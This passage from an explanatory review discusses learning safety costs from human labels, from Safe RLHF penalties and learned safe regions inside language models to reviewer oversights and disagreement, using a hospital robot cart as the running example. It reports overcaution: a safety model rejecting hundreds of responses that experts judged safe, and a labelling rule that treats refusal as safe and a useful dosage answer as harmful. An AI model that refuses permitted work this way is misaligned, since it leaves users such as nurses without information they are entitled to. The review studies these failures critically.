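When either model marked a response as safe, the experts agreed about nine times out of ten. But the Safe RLHF model rejected at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute this partly to sensitivity to words such as "dangerous". In one case, the model assigned a high cost to an answer that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith.

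Pandit and colleagues also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess as small as the designer wants. The guarantee is again about the average of a learned cost, despite the word "certifiable". They chose not to constrain each response because they expected training against the worst case to be brittle.

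A check on each response is easier to add after training. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a safe region among a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. From examples labelled safe or unsafe, they learn several linear conditions

$$\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

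where $f$ is a list of features derived from the representation. If any condition fails, the representation is outside the safe region, which makes the learned $H$ everything outside a solid with flat faces. While the model writes, their method nudges a representation that lies outside back towards the region and leaves the others alone. It preserved the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and made attacks succeed less often than most other defences did. No averaging over prompts takes place, but the boundary is still an estimate. On test examples, it was right about 84 to 91% of the time, depending on the language model.

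### What reviewers miss and dispute

The robot experiments provide little evidence about human reviewers. Chirra and colleagues, like Low and Kumar, used a script to generate labels from the true cost, and Li and colleagues assume feedback without noise or inconsistency. These methods can recover a cost that already exists as a program, but a hospital would use them because it has no such program.

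When a reviewer misses a harm, the learned cost is too low, whereas a cautious reviewer's errors make it too high. Suppose the nurse who labels the cart's recordings overlooks 16 of the 30 contacts with people because the cart's load hides them. Contact then appears in 16 recordings labelled safe and 14 labelled unsafe. The estimated probability that contact is safe is 0.53, so its learned cost is 0.

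Extra reviewers can correct occasional oversights, but not a mistake that all of them make. If every reviewer watches only for contact, they will all label the cart waiting across a fire door as safe. Written instructions can cause the same problem, since a crowdworker who follows Dai and colleagues' rules will label a harm outside their 14 categories as safe. A crowdworker without medical training may also approve a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose.

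Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of safety can vary with individual preferences, but their cost has to be 0 or 1. Suppose 50 reviewers watch the cart pass close behind a patient with dementia. Ten have cared for such patients and call it harmful, and the other 40 see nothing wrong. The estimated probability of being safe is 0.8, so the cost is 0, even if the ten are right. With different reviewers, the same behaviour could have a cost of 1.

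The hospital could keep the remaining 0.2 as a graded cost, but that number could arise in two ways. A fifth of reviewers may object to every close pass. The hospital then has to decide whose judgement counts, and it can do so only if it has kept each reviewer's labels separate. Or all reviewers may object to a fifth of close passes, such as those where the patient flinches. In that case, the hospital can add the patient's reaction to the state and separate the harmful passes from the rest.

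Stricter labelling instructions can make annotators agree by deciding the disputed cases for them in advance. Pandit and colleagues label a response as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's purpose. Under this rule, telling a nurse which dose of insulin is dangerous counts as harmful, but refusing to tell the nurse does not. A hospital might want the opposite labels, and it would have to decide that before labelling starts.
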